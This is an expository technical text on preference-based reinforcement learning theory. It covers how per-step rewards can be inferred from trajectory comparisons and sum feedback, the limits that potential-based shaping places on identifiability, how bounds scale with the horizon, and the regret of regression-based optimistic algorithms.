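# Learning per-step rewards from comparisons of whole trajectories: horizon dependence and credit assignment

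## Trajectories, comparisons and measures of learning cost

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In the textbook version, the program receives a numerical reward after every action. For many tasks nobody knows how to specify such a reward, but a person who watches two complete attempts can say which one went better. Preference-based reinforcement learning collects many of these comparisons, infers rewards for individual steps that would explain them, and then looks for behaviour with a high total inferred reward. Developers of large language models use a version of this method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

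The theory studies how much a program can learn from these answers. Each answer concerns a whole attempt, which may run to hundreds of steps, but the program has to work out what each step was worth. It is not obvious that this is possible, or that the number of answers needed stays manageable as attempts get longer.

### A robot folding a shirt

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes. It is hard to design a useful reward for every arm movement, but easy to check at the end whether the clothes are properly folded. A simplified version with one shirt and four moves is enough to introduce the terms.

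The *states* are the conditions the shirt can be in (flat, half-folded, bunched up or folded). The *actions* are the robot's possible moves, say a slow fold and a fast fold. The *transitions* are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. For example, a slow fold of a flat shirt might leave it half-folded with probability 0.8 and bunched up with probability 0.2. The process stops after H steps, where H is the *horizon*, here 4. One run of the process is an *episode*, and the full record of its states and actions, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), is a *trajectory*. This setup is called a finite-horizon Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

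Every step also has a reward r_h(s, a), a number for taking action a in state s at step h, which the learner may not see. The *return* R(τ) is the sum of these rewards along a trajectory. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from the current state and the step number, and its *value* is its average return. Suppose the policy "always fold slowly" leads to one of two runs. In run A all goes well, the rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, and the return is 2.6. In run B the shirt bunches up after the first move, the rewards are 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the return is 1.6. If A happens 80% of the time, the policy's value is 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 2.4.

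The same policy produced both runs, so a judge who prefers A to B here is responding to luck. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) identify this as one reason the problem is harder than learning from comparisons between plain options. The learner picks a policy, but the trajectory the judge sees also depends on the randomness of the environment.

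### What the learner sees

With *per-step feedback*, the learner sees a noisy reward after every action, so run A yields four numbers scattered around 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes this kind of feedback. Papers motivated by language models tend to call it process reward or process supervision and contrast it with outcome supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) is one example.

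With *sum feedback* the learner sees one noisy number per trajectory, whose mean is the return. For run A, that number is around 2.6. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, motivate it with self-driving cars: a person may well refuse to score every state and action of a drive, but might give one score for the whole drive. Assumptions about the noise differ between papers. For Efroni and colleagues the label is the sum of H independent noisy rewards, each between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most H/4. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, allow any label between 0 and H with the right mean, so its variance can reach H²/4. The noise variance in two results about "outcome reward" can therefore differ by a factor of H.

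With a *trajectory comparison* the learner sees only which of two trajectories the judge preferred. The standard model of the judge comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking by paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(γR(A)) / [exp(γR(A)) + exp(γR(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−γ(R(A) − R(B)))]

The two returns affect the choice probability only through their difference. The number γ (gamma) is the judge's sensitivity to that difference. Runs A and B differ by 1.0, so a judge with γ = 1 picks A about 73% of the time, one with γ = 3 about 95% of the time, and one with γ = 0.1 only slightly more than half the time. The curve flattens when the returns are far apart, so comparisons of such runs reveal little about the size of the gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the model to the Elo ratings of chess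 players, where a difference in points predicts who wins. Notation varies, and Novoseller and colleagues write the logistic version with a "temperature" equal to 1/γ.

Each of these signals contains only part of the information in the one before it. You can add up the per-step rewards to get the return, and use the formula to generate a comparison from two returns, but you can't recover the rewards from their sum or the returns from the comparison.

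### One answer, many steps

A comparison of two four-step runs gives one bit of information about eight steps. In general, the learner must attribute one answer to up to 2H steps, or fewer when the runs share steps, since shared steps cancel in the difference. This is the *credit assignment problem*, which Novoseller and colleagues define as determining which states and actions are responsible for the judge's preference. In the shirt example, the second step accounts for 0.6 of the difference and the last step for 0.4. But the answer "A" is equally consistent with the last step accounting for the whole difference and the second for none of it.

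Assuming that the return is a *sum* of per-step rewards makes the learning problem manageable. With two actions and 50 steps there are 2⁵⁰ action sequences, about a million billion, which is too many to judge one by one. But with four states there are only 4 × 2 × 50 = 400 unknown rewards. Each comparison is a noisy measurement of one weighted combination of these rewards, with weights that come from counting how often each run visits each state-action pair. Different pairs of runs weight the rewards differently, so many comparisons together can separate rewards that one comparison cannot, though they cannot separate all of them. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still uses the Bradley-Terry model for clips of an agent's behaviour, and notes that comparisons "do not uniquely identify the per-step reward function". In its method,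 people therefore also give reasons for their choices, and the reward model learns to predict those too.

Jia and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the relevant behaviour, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors can be large in practice. At a horizon of H = 100, one extra factor of H means a hundred times as much data, and two mean ten thousand times as much.

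### Regret, episodes and questions

Two measures of cost dominate the literature. *Regret* is the total return lost over K episodes relative to always using the best policy:

Regret(K) = Σₖ (V* − V^πₖ), for k = 1, …, K

Here V* is the best achievable value and πₖ is the policy the learner runs in episode k. If the best policy for the shirt has value 2.5, a robot that always folds slowly loses 0.1 per episode, or 100 over a thousand episodes, so its regret grows linearly. If the learner improves, regret grows more slowly, typically like √K. *Sample complexity* is the number of trajectories or comparisons needed to find a policy whose value is within ε (epsilon) of the best. It does not measure how badly the learner behaves along the way. It is the natural measure for offline learning, where the learner gets a fixed set of past trajectories and never acts.

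A regret bound also gives a sample complexity bound, because a policy picked at random from the K policies has an average shortfall equal to the regret divided by K. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove a regret bound of order √(SAH³K), leaving out logarithmic factors, for per-step feedback with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1 at every step. Dividing by K gives √(SAH³/K), which falls below ε once K reaches about SAH³/ε². A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. This is the online-learning baseline to which trajectory-level feedback can be compared.

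Zhang and colleagues count episodes; counted in single steps, their bound is SAH⁴/ε². Each comparison requires two runs, so a regret bound for comparisons has to include the shortfalls of both. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) averages the two shortfalls, while Novoseller and colleagues add them, so the two definitions of regret differ only by a factor of two.

The difference between running an episode and asking a question is much larger. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) counts interactions with the environment (sample complexity) separately from calls to human evaluators (query complexity), and shows that query complexity need not grow with sample complexity. Its learner asks about a trajectory only when the reward functions that remain plausible disagree about it, and otherwise generates the label itself.

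Whether the number of comparisons or the number of episodes matters more depends on which is harder to obtain. For Christiano and colleagues, it was comparisons, since their agents practised in simulators. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, taking three to five seconds per answer, and about 700 answers per task brought the agents close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The two expenses were still similar in money terms. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 for a day of computing and about $36 for five thousand labels at minimum wage. Novoseller and colleagues consider settings where trying out a behaviour is as burdensome as asking about it, such as a robot that works with people, so reducing the number of questions by running a million extra episodes would not help.

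### Two scales for the same reward

Bounds from different papers often aren't directly comparable because the papers measure reward in different units. On the *unit-step scale*, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return lies between 0 and H. On the *unit-return scale*, the whole return lies between 0 and 1. Run A's return of 2.6 on the unit-step scale becomes 0.65 on the unit-return scale.

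An error of ε on the unit-return scale is an error of Hε on the unit-step scale. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, use the unit-return scale, and their algorithm for sum feedback needs on the order of H³/ε² episodes, times factors for the complexity of the environment and of the function classes. To get within ε on the unit-step scale, the algorithm has to get within ε/H on its own scale:

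H³ / (ε/H)² = H⁵/ε²

Converting from unit-return to unit-step scaling therefore multiplies any bound with ε² in the denominator by H², and any regret bound by H.

Comparing bounds stated on different scales leads to wrong conclusions. Ren and Xie need about H⁴/ε² trajectories to learn offline from sum feedback on the unit-step scale. On that scale, the H³ of Chen and colleagues becomes H⁵, so the number of trajectories grows faster with H when exploring online than when learning from good existing data. The unconverted exponents suggest the opposite. The corrected comparison is still rough because the two settings differ in other ways. Later sections give the scale of every bound they quote.

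The two conventions also admit different tasks, which limits conversion between them. Dividing unit-step rewards by H gives at most 1/H per step, but the unit-return scale lets a single step carry the entire reward, as when a robot is rewarded only on completion. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that the unit-return assumption is therefore more general. An upper bound proved under it carries over to the unit-step scale, though the reverse can fail. They report that some earlier algorithms needed about SA/ε² episodes at high accuracy when each step's reward was at most 1/H, but that the guarantee weakened to SAH²/ε² when only the total was limited. A lower bound whose hard example relies on one large reward also applies to unit-step problems, but without the extra H², because multiplying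 the example's rewards by H would break the unit-step rule.

The same paper proves that, with per-step feedback on the unit-return scale, the number of episodes needs to grow only logarithmically with H, although its bound has much worse dependence on S, A and ε. So part of the H³ in the usual unit-step bound comes from the choice of units. On the unit-return scale, the benchmark bound of Zhang and colleagues becomes SAH/ε² for evenly spread rewards. The remaining H arises because they let the transitions differ at every step, which multiplies the number of transition probabilities to learn.

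For comparisons, rescaling returns also changes γ. If returns shrink by a factor of H, γ must grow by the same factor for the judge to give the same answers. Chen and colleagues obtain H³/ε² for comparisons too, but their statement omits constants that depend on the sensitivity, which they call β. For a judge with a fixed γ on the unit-step scale, β grows in proportion to H, and those constants may grow with it. The converted figure of H⁵/ε² holds for sum feedback, but it holds for comparisons only if β stays fixed, which means the judge becomes less sensitive per unit of reward as trajectories get longer.

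### Origins

Experiments came well before theoretical guarantees on how many comparisons a task would need. Around 2011 and 2012, several groups, including those of Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson and Johannes Fürnkranz, published methods for learning from rankings or preferences. Akrour's group asked people to compare whole trajectories in small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues instead used deep neural networks and clips of one or two seconds, and applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the summed reward of each clip. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human time. One of their simulated robots learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

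In 2019, Novoseller and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. It is asymptotic, so it describes long-run behavior but doesn't give the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) added an analysis of sample complexity. According to Pacchiano and colleagues, that analysis relies on consistency conditions on the preferences and doesn't prove that its rates are optimal. Efroni and colleagues studied sum feedback the same year. In 2021, Chatterji and colleagues reduced the feedback to a single yes-or-no verdict per episode, and Pacchiano and colleagues proved regret bounds for trajectory comparisons that hold after any finite number of rounds. The 2025 and 2026 papers by Jia, Chen, Ren and their co-authors extend the theory to state spaces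 too large to list, and Ren and Xie determine the exact extra power of H that sum feedback introduces in their offline setting.

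## Which per-step rewards comparisons can determine

Even if a learner has the judge compare the same pairs of runs until it knows every choice probability exactly, it cannot determine every per-step reward. Most of what it cannot learn does not affect the choice of policy, but if the pairs are badly chosen, repeating the comparisons may never identify the best policy.

### Count vectors

List how often a run visits each state-action pair, and you have its *count vector*, x(τ). Put the unknown rewards in the same order, as a vector r. Multiplying each count by the matching reward and adding up gives the return, so the return is an inner product:

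R(τ) = x(τ) · r

Efroni and colleagues use two versions of the count vector x(τ). It has SA entries, each between 0 and H, if rewards do not depend on the step number, and SAH entries, each 0 or 1, if they do. If the reward is a weighted sum of p features of each step, x(τ) needs only p entries, which are the feature totals over the trajectory. A policy's value has the same form as a trajectory's total reward, with the policy's average count vector in place of x(τ).

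Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the log-odds that the judge prefers run A to run B:

log[P / (1 − P)] = γ (x(A) − x(B)) · r

A comparison depends on the rewards only through the difference between the two trajectories' count vectors. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives a short proof that each choice probability corresponds to exactly one return difference if the learner knows γ. Otherwise, it learns the rewards only up to a positive scale factor, which doesn't change which policy is best.

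Suppose a dataset of comparisons has count-vector differences z₁, …, zₙ. Two reward vectors r and r′ predict the same answers if and only if zᵢ · (r − r′) = 0 for every i. If the rewards can be any size, the data therefore determine a combination w · r if and only if w lies in the *span* of the differences, meaning that some weighted sum of z₁, …, zₙ equals w. The learner can find the gap in value between two policies only if the difference of their average count vectors lies in that span.

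*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of this condition for p features. There must be p + 1 trajectories whose feature totals, with a column of ones added, form a full-rank matrix. In principle, a small number of comparisons linking those trajectories then determines how all others compare. Raw visit counts never meet this condition, because each trajectory's counts add up to H, so the column of ones is redundant. According to the paper, real datasets need many more comparisons, since usually nobody knows whether the reward is linear in the chosen features.

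### Two steps, two actions

A small example shows the condition at work. There are two steps, one state per step, and two actions, L and R. At step one L earns 0.2 and R earns 0.8. At step two L earns 0.5 and R earns 0.1. That makes four unknown rewards and four possible runs:

| Run | L at step 1 | R at step 1 | L at step 2 | R at step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
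| LR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| RL | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| RR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The count vectors of RL and LL differ by (−1, 1, 0, 0), so the comparison depends only on g₁ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the gain from playing R instead of L at step one. A judge with γ = 1 picks RL about 65% of the time, and log(0.65/0.35) is about 0.6. Comparing LR with LL depends only on the corresponding gain at step two, g₂ = 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the same judge picks LR about 40% of the time.

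Comparisons can determine only those two gaps. RR against LL gives g₁ + g₂, RL against LR gives g₁ − g₂, and every other pair of runs also gives a linear combination of g₁ and g₂. The learner therefore gets two numbers for four unknown rewards, but these are enough to find the best run. Since g₁ is positive, R is better at step one, and since g₂ is negative, L is better at step two, so the best run is RL. The learner can't discover that RL returns 1.3, because rewards of 0 and 0.6 at step one and 0.4 and 0 at step two produce the same answers with every return 0.3 lower.

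The learner can determine g₁ and g₂ without seeing RL. If the data contain only LL, LR and RR, comparing LL with LR gives g₂, comparing LL with RR gives g₁ + g₂, and subtraction gives g₁. In count vectors, RL equals LL plus RR minus LR. Because returns are sums of per-step rewards, the learner can identify a run as the best even if nobody has ever carried it out.

Remove LR as well, so that half the runs are LL and half are RR. Every state-action pair still appears in half the data, and RL visits each of its pairs only twice as often as the data do. By a state-by-state measure of coverage this is a good dataset. But the only difference left is (−1, 1, −1, 1), which fixes g₁ + g₂ = 0.2 and nothing else. Very different rewards now fit equally well:

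| Rewards (step 1: L, R; step 2: L, R) | LL | RR | RL | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8; 0.5, 0.1 (true) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.2; 0.1, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.3, 0.4; 0.4, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A learner that settled on the second row would choose LR and collect 0.3, which is 1.0 less than the best return. More answers would not help, since all three rows give the same choice probability. Numerical scores for whole runs would not help either, because the returns of LL and RR do not change from row to row. Per-step feedback would solve the problem, since the two runs together contain all four rewards.

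The problem arises because the actions in this dataset are correlated, with R at step two occurring only after R at step one. A policy that tossed a coin at each step would produce all four runs. Jia and colleagues assume that the data come from a single policy whose choices depend only on the current state, and their change of trajectory measure lemma, which a later section explains, depends on this assumption. Pooling runs from two people, one who always plays L and one who always plays R, breaks the assumption and produces the dataset above.

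### What no comparison can settle

In the two-step example, even a complete dataset left two numbers undetermined, one per step. The same thing happens in any task with a fixed horizon H. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every return by cH, which cancels in the difference between two returns. If rewards may depend on the step number, each step can have its own constant.

There is a larger family of changes called *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Give every state s at step h an arbitrary number Φ_h(s), its potential, with Φ_{H+1} = 0 after the last step. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′:

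r′_h(s, a, s′) = r_h(s, a) + Φ_{h+1}(s′) − Φ_h(s)

Each move earns the potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Along a run, every potential except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes:

R′(τ) = R(τ) − Φ₁(s₁)

If all runs start in the same state, every return shifts by the same amount, so no comparison changes. The per-step constants are the special case in which the potential depends only on the step.

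*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that this list is complete, apart from rewards for transitions that no run can reach. The proof is for endless tasks with discounted rewards, but the argument also works for a fixed horizon if the state includes the step number. Suppose two reward functions agree on all return differences, so that their returns differ by a constant k on every run. Runs that reach a state s through the same opening steps can differ only in what follows, so the difference between the two reward functions, summed over the steps after s, must be the same total, Φ(s), for every continuation. The two rewards for a single move from s to s′ can then differ only by Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping.

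When transitions are deterministic and there are two actions and a single starting state, each reachable state at each step has two unknown rewards, one for each action, and one free potential. The learner can therefore determine only half as many independent numbers as there are rewards, however many answers it collects.

Comparisons can determine somewhat more about the reward when transitions are random. A reward that depends only on the state and action cannot include Φ_{h+1}(s′) for the state that follows, only its average over the possible next states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an expert's behaviour leaves this averaged form of shaping undetermined. But the averages do not telescope on an individual run. A run that reaches a state with above-average Φ gets a different total from one that reaches a state with below-average Φ, so comparing the two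 can reveal a change in the reward that the expert's behaviour cannot.

### Why the best policy survives

Shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the average of Φ₁ over the starting states, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies in the same task. It also subtracts Φ_h(s) from the expected future return of every action available in s, so the gaps between actions don't change. Ren and Xie make the same point about a uniform shift of all returns. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, give each whole trajectory a reward without assuming that the reward splits into steps, which leaves only one additive constant undetermined. The rest of the ambiguity in per-step rewards comes from dividing the return among the steps.

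Recovering the rewards and finding a good policy are therefore different problems, and a measure of the first can be misleading about the second. Ren and Xie define a "reward process coefficient" as the largest possible ratio of the squared per-step differences between two reward functions to the squared difference between their totals. They introduce it for outcomes that need not be sums, but it can be infinite even for ordinary sums. In the two-step example, raising both rewards at step one by 0.1 and lowering both at step two by 0.1 changes every reward but no total. Yet with all four runs in the data, the learner finds RL without difficulty, and Ren and Xie's guarantee for summed rewards does not use the coefficient.

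All of this depends on the judge sometimes making mistakes. In the shirt example, a slow fold leads to run A (return 2.6) 80% of the time and to run B (return 1.6) otherwise, so its expected return is 2.4. If a fast fold always leads to run C, the slow fold is better when C returns 2.3 and the fast fold is better when C returns 2.5. A judge who never makes mistakes ranks the runs A, C, B in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which fold is better. A judge with γ = 3 prefers A to C about 71% of the time in the first case and 57% in the second, so the learner can tell the two cases apart. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons reveal strictly less than Bradley-Terry ones because the rate of mistakes depends on the gap between the returns. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, neither of which human judges provide.

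### When the ambiguity causes harm

The guarantee covers the task in which the judge made the comparisons. It can fail when a developer reuses the learned rewards somewhere else.

A learned reward can fit every comparison and still mislead a robot when the dynamics change. Suppose that on one fabric, a slow fold always leaves a flat shirt half-folded and a fast fold always leaves it bunched up. The learned reward could be 1 too high for the slow fold and 1 too low for every move from the half-folded state. These errors cancel on every run, so no comparison reveals them. On a slippery fabric where slow folds also bunch the shirt up, no later step offsets the slow fold's extra 1. The robot will then fold slowly even if the true reward for folding fast is 0.9 higher.

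Letting the learned reward also depend on the next state would avoid this failure, because the potentials then telescope under any transitions. It would not help with moves that were impossible on the old fabric, because the data never constrained their rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for rewards that are inferred from expert behaviour and can also depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities change, the average reward in the new task can take any value. The theorem does not apply to comparisons of individual runs, because these depend on the state that actually followed.

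**Variable episode length.** Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best unless all runs have the same number of steps. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is the quickest. If the judge compares only equally long clips from before the goal, a reward of +1 per step fits the comparisons just as well, but a robot trained on it would avoid the goal for as long as possible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that summed-reward comparisons are not guaranteed to identify a suitable reward when runs of different lengths are possible from the same state. Showing the judge complete runs of different lengths helps, because the constant then adds a different amount to each run's total and no longer cancels.

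The shift in the return, Φ₁(s₁), depends on the run's starting state. If the judge only compares runs with the same start, the comparisons don't determine how one start compares with another. This doesn't matter for a policy that has no control over its starting state. But a robot choosing which of two shirts to fold first would need that information, and so would anyone using the learned reward to compare runs from different starts. Comparing runs across starting states provides it, leaving undetermined only a constant shared by all starting states.

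Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons uniquely determine the reward of every possible transition if the judge will compare fragments of any length, including a single move against an empty fragment worth zero. The reward of a move equals the log-odds that the judge prefers it to the empty fragment, divided by the judge's sensitivity. However, a person probably could not answer "is this arm movement better than nothing?" as consistently as this method requires.

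### Advantage functions work as rewards, Q-functions may not

Since many per-step rewards lead to the same best policy, a developer can pick whichever is easiest to estimate. Jia and colleagues study two candidates that people already use when training language models, the Q-function and the advantage function of some policy μ, which may be a poor one. The *Q-function* Q^μ(s, a) is the average return from state s onward if the program takes action a and then follows μ. The *value function* V^μ(s) is the same average when μ chooses the first action too. The *advantage function* is A^μ = Q^μ − V^μ. The developer can estimate all three from outcomes alone, by letting μ finish the task many times from the same point and averaging the results.

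Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy is a valid per-step reward. Writing it out shows why:

A^μ_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + (average of V^μ_{h+1} over the next state) − V^μ_h(s)

This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping in its averaged form, with V^μ as the potential. Summing it along each run of any policy π and averaging over runs gives the value of π minus the value of μ. The value of μ is the same for every π, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

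An accurate estimate of the advantage function is enough to find a good policy. If the estimate's root-mean-square error is δ under some distribution of state-action pairs, the resulting policy loses at most 2H√C · δ, plus any shortfall from imperfect optimisation. C is the largest ratio between how often any policy visits a pair and the pair's probability under that distribution.

The Q-function lacks the final term, −V^μ_h(s). Each step therefore earns credit for the future and no later step pays it back, so a policy collects a bonus for passing through states where μ would do well. Jia and colleagues give a two-step counterexample. From the start, one action leads to state b and the other to state c, both with no reward. In b the two actions earn 1 and 0, and in c they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The best plan is to go to b and earn 1. Let μ be a policy that goes to b and would take the worse action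 in either state:

| Plan | True return | Sum of Q^μ | Sum of A^μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to b, then take the better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Go to c, then take the better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Training on Q^μ sends the program to c, which reduces its return by 1/3. Q^μ assigns 0 to going to b because μ would not use the opportunity there, and this error never cancels out. The advantages sum to the true returns here because μ earns 0.

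Using a Q-function as the reward can fail only when there is a choice between states. The L and R example has one state per step, so the missing V^μ is a constant at each step and a Q-function would have worked. The counterexample proves that Q-functions can mislead, which is a reason to subtract V^μ, but it does not show how often this happens in practice. An advantage function also depends on the old transitions, so it is no safer than any other shaped reward when the dynamics change.

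Some learned reward models may unintentionally be advantage functions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a judge who responds to how good the decisions were rather than to the rewards they happened to bring. A learner that assumes the judge compares summed rewards then fits the advantage function of the best policy and treats it as the reward. By Jia and colleagues' theorem, this mistake does not change which policy is best if the horizon is fixed and the fit is exact.

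## Estimating per-step rewards from trajectory totals

A comparison adds up the rewards of each run and reduces the gap between the totals to a single bit. Sum feedback gives the learner each run's total directly, so it isolates the effect of aggregation. It also reveals slightly more about the rewards than comparisons do, because the learner sees the level of each return as well as the differences. In the two-step example with actions L and R, totals determine three numbers, one more than comparisons do, but they still don't determine whether a constant amount of reward belongs to the first step or the second.

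### Credit assignment as a regression

Efroni and colleagues treat the problem as linear regression. A run's visit counts x(τ) are the inputs, its noisy label V is the output, and the unknown rewards r are the coefficients. In their setting, rewards and transitions do not depend on the step number, so they estimate SA coefficients.

Suppose the shirt-folding robot makes four moves per run, each a slow fold, a fast fold or a smoothing move. To keep the example small, let each move earn the same reward in every state: 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The learner doesn't know these numbers. It sees the counts and the noisy labels of three runs:

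| Run | Slow folds | Fast folds | Smoothing moves | True return | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

With the true returns, simple arithmetic would recover the reward for each kind of move, even though nobody scored individual moves. The three runs together contain four moves of each kind and return 4.8, so one move of each kind is worth 1.2 in total. Run 1 consists of one move of each kind plus an extra slow fold, so a slow fold is worth 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. The same subtraction gives 0.3 for a fast fold and 0.1 for smoothing.

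The noisy labels add up to 5.2, which makes one move of each kind worth 1.3 and gives estimates of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner now overrates slow folds and wrongly puts smoothing ahead of fast folds, so it needs more runs. Once there are more runs than unknowns, usually no set of rewards fits every label. Least squares picks the rewards with the smallest total squared error. Efroni and colleagues add a penalty of λ (lambda) times the squared length of the reward vector, which gives a formula for the estimate:

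r̂ = M⁻¹ Σₖ x(τₖ) Vₖ, where M = λI + Σₖ x(τₖ) x(τₖ)ᵀ

I is the identity matrix. M records which combinations of state-action pairs the runs have covered, and the penalty makes M invertible from the first episode on. If several reward vectors fit the labels equally well, the penalty selects the shortest one.

The penalty also pulls every estimate towards zero. Efroni and colleagues set λ = H, which is 4 here, and the three noisy labels then give estimates of 0.46, 0.28 and 0.30. This pull is strong but weakens as data accumulate. If the robot repeated each run 100 times and the noise averaged out, the estimates would be 0.78, 0.30 and 0.11.

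### The confidence ellipsoid

Some combinations of rewards are much easier to estimate than others. Suppose each label in the example has noise with standard deviation σ, and the learner fits the rewards without the penalty. It gets the sum of the three rewards by adding three labels and dividing by four, so the standard error is 0.43σ. It gets the gap between a slow and a fast fold by subtracting one label from another, so the standard error is 1.41σ. The plausible reward vectors therefore form an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in the direction of the sum and wide in the direction of the gaps.

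For any weights w, the standard error of w · r̂ is σ√(wᵀM⁻¹w) when there is no penalty. The quantity under the root is small if past runs resemble w and large if they don't. Efroni and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after every episode at once, the true rewards satisfy

√[(r − r̂)ᵀ M (r − r̂)] ≤ β, where β is of order √(SAH) when λ = H

The √H in β comes from the label's noise, whose standard deviation is at most √H/2 given the pairs the run visited. The √(SA) arises because the guarantee covers every direction in a space with SA dimensions.

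If a policy visits each pair (s, a) an average of d(s, a) times, its value is d · r. The ellipsoid implies that the estimated value d · r̂ is off by at most β√(dᵀM⁻¹d). In the example, the uncertainty √(dᵀM⁻¹d) is 1 for a repeat of run 1. It is 3.3 for a run of four slow folds, because the robot has never made more than two slow folds in one run.

### Policies as options in a linear bandit

When the transitions are known, the learner can compute d for every policy. Choosing a policy is then a *linear bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy weighted sum of that option's known features. The weights are unknown. Here the options are policies, the features are average visit counts and the weights are per-step rewards. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but their payoffs all depend on the same 20 unknown rewards.

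Efroni and colleagues adapt a standard optimistic bandit algorithm. Before each episode, it scores every policy by adding the largest error the ellipsoid allows to the policy's estimated value, then runs the policy with the highest score. In the folding example, a run of four slow folds has the highest estimate and no other run has a larger uncertainty, so the robot tries it. Either the return is high or the learner learns that it overrated slow folds.

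The regret bound follows in a few lines. As long as the ellipsoid contains the true rewards, the chosen policy's score is at least the best policy's value. The loss in an episode is therefore at most twice the chosen policy's error allowance, 2β√(dᵀM⁻¹d). Each run also adds to M and reduces the uncertainty of similar policies, so the uncertainties can't stay large for long. Over K episodes they add up to order √(SAHK), leaving out logarithmic factors. Multiplying by β gives

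√(SAH) × √(SAHK) = SAH√K

This bound is on the unit-step scale, as are all the bounds in this section except those that allow rewards of a different fixed size. It holds for every K but is informative only when it is below HK, the most reward the learner can lose over K episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that requires more than (SA)² episodes, which is 400 for 10 states and 2 actions.

The bound is too large by a factor of √H. Efroni and colleagues point out that general linear bandit theory suggests SA√(HK) when the noise is of order √H. Their analysis would give the same SAH√K even if the label's noise were of order H, with λ raised to H², so the smaller noise doesn't improve their bound. The extra factor comes from the early episodes, when a policy's uncertainty can be as large as √H.

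*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) removes the extra factor by exploring first. The paper mainly studies feedback on parts of a run, with whole runs as a special case. Its algorithm starts by running a mix of policies chosen to collect as much data as possible in the least-explored direction of reward space. Afterwards no policy's uncertainty exceeds 1, and the regret is SA√(HK) plus a fixed term of order z²H⁵, where z is large when some combination of pairs is hard to explore. Rewards and transitions again don't vary by step, and each step adds independent noise of constant size, so the label's noise is of order √H.

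For H = 10 and z = 1, the exploration phase takes over 300,000 episodes, not counting a logarithmic factor. It also requires a mix of policies that explores every direction, which is impossible if the state includes the step number. In that case, no amount of data can determine how to divide a constant reward among the steps. The penalty in Efroni and colleagues' estimator handles this case.

### Why the learner should count actual visits

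A standard linear bandit algorithm would regress the labels on d, the average counts of the policy it chose. Efroni and colleagues instead use the counts from the observed run, which keeps the reward estimate valid when the transitions are unknown.

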